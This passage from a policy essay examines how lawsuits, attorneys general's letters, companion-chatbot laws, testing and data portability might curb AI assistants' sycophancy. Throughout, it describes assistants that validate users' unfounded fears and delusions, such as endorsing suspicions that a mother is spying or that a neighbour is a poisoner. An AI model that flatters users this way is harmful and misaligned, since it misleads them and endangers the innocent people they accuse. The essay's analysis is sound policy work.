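The states' earlier campaign against Meta gives some idea of how large penalties can be, but accounts of it differ. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) puts Meta's August settlement over children's safety at $18 billion. The article on the eight states says the same legal strategy won $942 million from Meta, so the figures may cover different things. In the game, $18 billion equals 45 users, more than enough to make validation unprofitable, while $942 million equals about 2.4. Even the larger sum would deter less than it seems to if it was a single payment for many years of conduct.

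OpenAI replied that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The company benefits from moving attention away from itself, but it has a point. If only the market leader has to restrain its assistant, some of its users can move to a rival that has not changed. Similarly, in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a newspaper can lose out if it alone is honest.

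Liability can also do harm, because a company that fears lawsuits might stop its assistant from discussing suspicions at all. The woman whose husband may be tracking her phone would then get no help.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, and families had sued it over the deaths of children who used it. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and on 4 November the court approved rules for selling its assets, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A company formed one day before it bid made the opening offer of $10 million.

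The assets included extremely private conversations. Hong (2026) wrote in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the opening deal put no privacy limits on the buyer, and 42 attorneys general objected. Jones (2026) argued in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should also pause the sale of the AI models until it knew whether the company had a legal right to the data behind them.

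In early December, a buyer won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service will continue and that the buyer will not receive accounts or data belonging to under-18s. The attorneys general had cited more than 20 million monthly users, so the winning bid was about $1.60 per user.

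Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) links the company's bankruptcy filing to high costs as well as legal trouble, so harm to users may not fully explain its failure. Character.AI had also stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in 2025, as Giella describes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. That restriction probably reduced its number of users, so other companies could equally take its failure as a warning against being careful. The public evidence doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed.

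The sale does show a limit to liability, because a company worth $32 million cannot pay a $50 million judgment. Once a judgment would bankrupt a company, the threat of larger damages adds no deterrence. Buyers in bankruptcy sales also usually take the assets free of most earlier claims. Lawsuits may therefore do too little to restrain either small companion companies, which can't pay large judgments, or large ones, which can pay them easily.

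### The attorneys general's letter and two investigations

Ten months before the eight states sued, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Character.AI's maker. They warned that "sycophantic and delusional" answers might break existing laws (Attorneys General, 2025). The letter counts validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions as sycophancy, in almost the same words OpenAI used to describe its failed update. It also cites Soelberg's killing of his mother.

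The letter asks for 16 safeguards. These would do the most to change how companies treat frightened users:

- Keep decisions about safety separate from decisions about revenue.
- Judge staff and leaders on safety, instead of only on growth or revenue.
- Recall a product if the company cannot stop dangerous answers.
- Let independent researchers test models before release and publish the results without the company's approval.
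- Tell users if they received a potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional answer.

The first two address the kind of pressure that OpenAI's Code Orange message put on its staff. The last could help users discover that an assistant had misled them, which is when they are most likely to punish it. For example, the dog's owner might learn that ChatGPT had agreed with her too readily, but nobody would tell her neighbour. The letter does ask companies to say when they will report threats of violence to the police, though most false accusations involve no threat.

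Its definition of a delusional answer is too broad to enforce. It covers any answer that is false or likely to mislead, including one that gets the date of a battle wrong.

The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to the changes by 16 January 2026. OpenAI responded publicly and Microsoft declined to comment, according to Friedman's *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* (2025). Letters like this have no legal force, but Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* notes that they put companies on notice. This could matter in later lawsuits over a failure to warn, because a company that received the letter would struggle to claim it didn't know about the danger. The signatories listed in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*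 (2025) include Florida and five of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October.

Investigators can also demand internal company documents that outsiders would not otherwise see. In June 2026, a group of states sent OpenAI a subpoena covering advertising, engagement, retention and sycophancy, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). Those records could show whether managers knew that a more agreeable model was bringing people back and what they did about it.

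The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had asked similar questions in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion products make money from engagement and how they test for harm, especially to children. The orders were part of an industry study, which does not itself lead to penalties. Neither investigation appears to focus on people whom users accuse.

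### What the new laws require

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. An operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if they could reasonably think otherwise. It must also have a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users to crisis services. Every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An earlier draft would have restricted techniques for increasing engagement, but legislators removed that part.

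New York's companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. Companies must also remind all users, not only minors, at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The state can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that breaks the law. An assistant could fully comply with both states' laws and still tell a user every evening that her neighbour was a poisoner.

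Washington State's HB 2225, passed in 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027, addresses the problem more directly. It requires companies to prevent companion chatbots from using manipulative techniques on minors, such as excessive praise meant to prolong use. A California bill, AB 1064, would have gone further by restricting children's access to companion chatbots that could prioritize validating the child's beliefs over factual accuracy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he thought it might amount to a ban on children using such products.

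The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these laws that clearly protects people other than the user. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm to that person or another person. The neighbour could be that other person. The ban applies even when the distortion is an effect rather than the objective, but it is unclear whether sycophancy that emerged by accident in training counts as purposefully manipulative.

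The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with $40 billion in revenue could be fined up to $2.8 billion, equivalent to seven users in the game. A fine of that size would make validation unprofitable if 54.6 percent of users chose by feeling, but not if 70 percent did.

China's internet regulator proposed the broadest rules in December 2025. Its draft covered AI that imitates a human personality and interacts with users emotionally. Companies would have had to watch for extreme emotions and dependence, intervene in those cases, and remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The draft would also have barred companies from designing products to replace social contact or control users' psychology. These rules address the business incentive directly, but they require companies to monitor their users'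 feelings closely.

Most of these laws are written for companion chatbots, but Soelberg used ChatGPT, and the dog's owner would probably use a general assistant too. California's definition might cover ChatGPT because it can remember users and discuss their personal lives, but the law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. Legislators had a reason to limit the laws' scope, since a tool that fixes spreadsheets doesn't need a crisis procedure. They could avoid leaving out general assistants by basing duties on the conversation instead of the product, so that any assistant that discussed whether a particular person meant the user harm would have to follow the same rules.

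### Free speech and who decides that a fear is unfounded

American companies can argue that the First Amendment protects an assistant's answers from government control because they are speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage of the case about the 14-year-old Character.AI user who died by suicide. In the Florida State University case, a widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

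The families' lawyers avoid part of this problem by challenging the product's design instead of particular sentences. A court can consider whether OpenAI should have trained a model on thumbs-up ratings without deciding which opinions ChatGPT may express. But when an assistant tells a man that his mother is spying on him, the words cause much of the harm, and a judge would struggle to separate them from the design that produced them.

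Users also have an interest in hearing alarming opinions, because some turn out to be right. A regulator that could declare fears unfounded might protect a powerful person from true accusations, or a government from criticism. The Chinese draft illustrates this danger, because it banned emotional manipulation alongside rumours and content that endangers national security.

Laws could regulate how an assistant handles evidence without dictating its conclusions. The Spanish Inquisition's rules did not deny that witches existed, but they made it harder to condemn someone on another suspect's word. A rule for assistants could similarly forbid presenting a guess about a named person's guilt as an established fact, without requiring the assistant to tell the user they are wrong. Someone would still have to judge whether the evidence justified a statement, and some cases would be hard, but courts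 make similar judgments about newspapers in defamation suits.

The neighbour could bring a defamation claim himself, since telling one other person a damaging falsehood can be enough, but he would have to find out about the private chat and prove that the company was at fault. In 2025, a court in Georgia rejected a radio host's claim against OpenAI over a false accusation that ChatGPT had generated about him. ChatGPT had displayed warnings that it could be wrong, and the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. A case in which the user did believe the accusation might end differently.

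### Outside testing and access to conversations

Independent testers can find failures that a company missed or did not want to publish. In October 2026, the watchdog group Common Sense Media said that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it could offer a safe version. Outside researchers have also measured how often assistants endorse delusions and how they respond to people in crisis. But neither kind of test measures how often an assistant would help an ordinary user blame an innocent colleague, or worsen a moderate worry.

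A useful test would report separate error rates for weak and strong accusations. Suppose one assistant endorses 30 of 100 weak accusations and dismisses 5 of 100 strong ones, while another endorses 5 weak ones and dismisses 40 strong ones. The second is better for people like the neighbour but worse for users in real danger. Publishing both figures would let careful buyers, such as schools and employers, choose for themselves, but it would do less for someone who picks an assistant because it makes her feel understood.

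Researchers need a great many real conversations to measure how common the problem is, because tests with invented users cannot show this. Anthropic judged that 0.076 percent of Claude's conversations had a severe potential to distort users' beliefs. At that rate, a researcher with 10,000 donated conversations would expect to find 7.6 cases, with a typical random variation of about 2.8 (the square root of 7.6). If the true rate rose by half, the expected count would be 11.4, an increase that could easily be due to chance. With a million conversations, the same rise would take the expected count from 760 to 1,140, far more than chance could explain.

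Only the companies have that many conversations, and Character.AI's bankruptcy shows why users might not want copies to spread. An auditor could instead run its own classifier on a company's servers, much as Anthropic did in its study of Claude, and take away only the totals. There is already a precedent for compulsory access in the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers a route to data held by very large online platforms and search engines.

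Incident reports are cheaper, but they include only what somebody notices. The attorneys general want companies to keep a public log of harmful answers and to respond to the most dangerous within about 24 hours. From July 2027, SB 243 will require companion chatbot companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users were in distress or because the company got better at recognising distress, so it can't be used to assign blame.

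People who have never used an assistant should also be able to report one. A neighbour who received an accusing letter drafted by an AI agent could send it to the company or a regulator without an account. A hundred such letters might reveal a pattern that the assistant's users had no reason to report.

### Making it easier to leave

Some regulators want to make switching services easier, so that a company cannot keep dissatisfied customers just because it holds their history. European data protection law already gives people a right to transfer to another service much of the data they have provided. Easier switching could help or harm frightened users, depending on why they switch.

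The game shows how. Suppose only a share *m* of users is willing to switch, while the rest stay evenly divided between the two companies. The gain from validating fears becomes:

*m* × (100*s* − 50)

With *s* at 0.7 and *m* at 0.25, a company gains 5 users by validating fears. If validating also hurts the company as much as losing 10 users would, it will check fears against the evidence instead. If easier switching raises *m* to 1, the gain grows to 20 users and the company does better by validating. With *s* at 0.4, however, the same change raises the number of users a company would lose by validating from 2.5 to 10. Easier switching therefore strengthens the incentive to give whichever answers users already reward, and it would be safer to introduce it along with tests or rules that help users recognise a bad answer.

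The memory a user takes to a new assistant also matters. If the dog's owner switched assistants without it, she would have to explain why she suspected her neighbour, and the new assistant might ask what she had actually seen. If she brought it with her, it might contain the line "User's neighbour is poisoning her dog", which the new assistant could accept as fact. An exported memory should therefore record who made each claim and what evidence there was for it, so that the new assistant does not treat the old one's guesses as facts.
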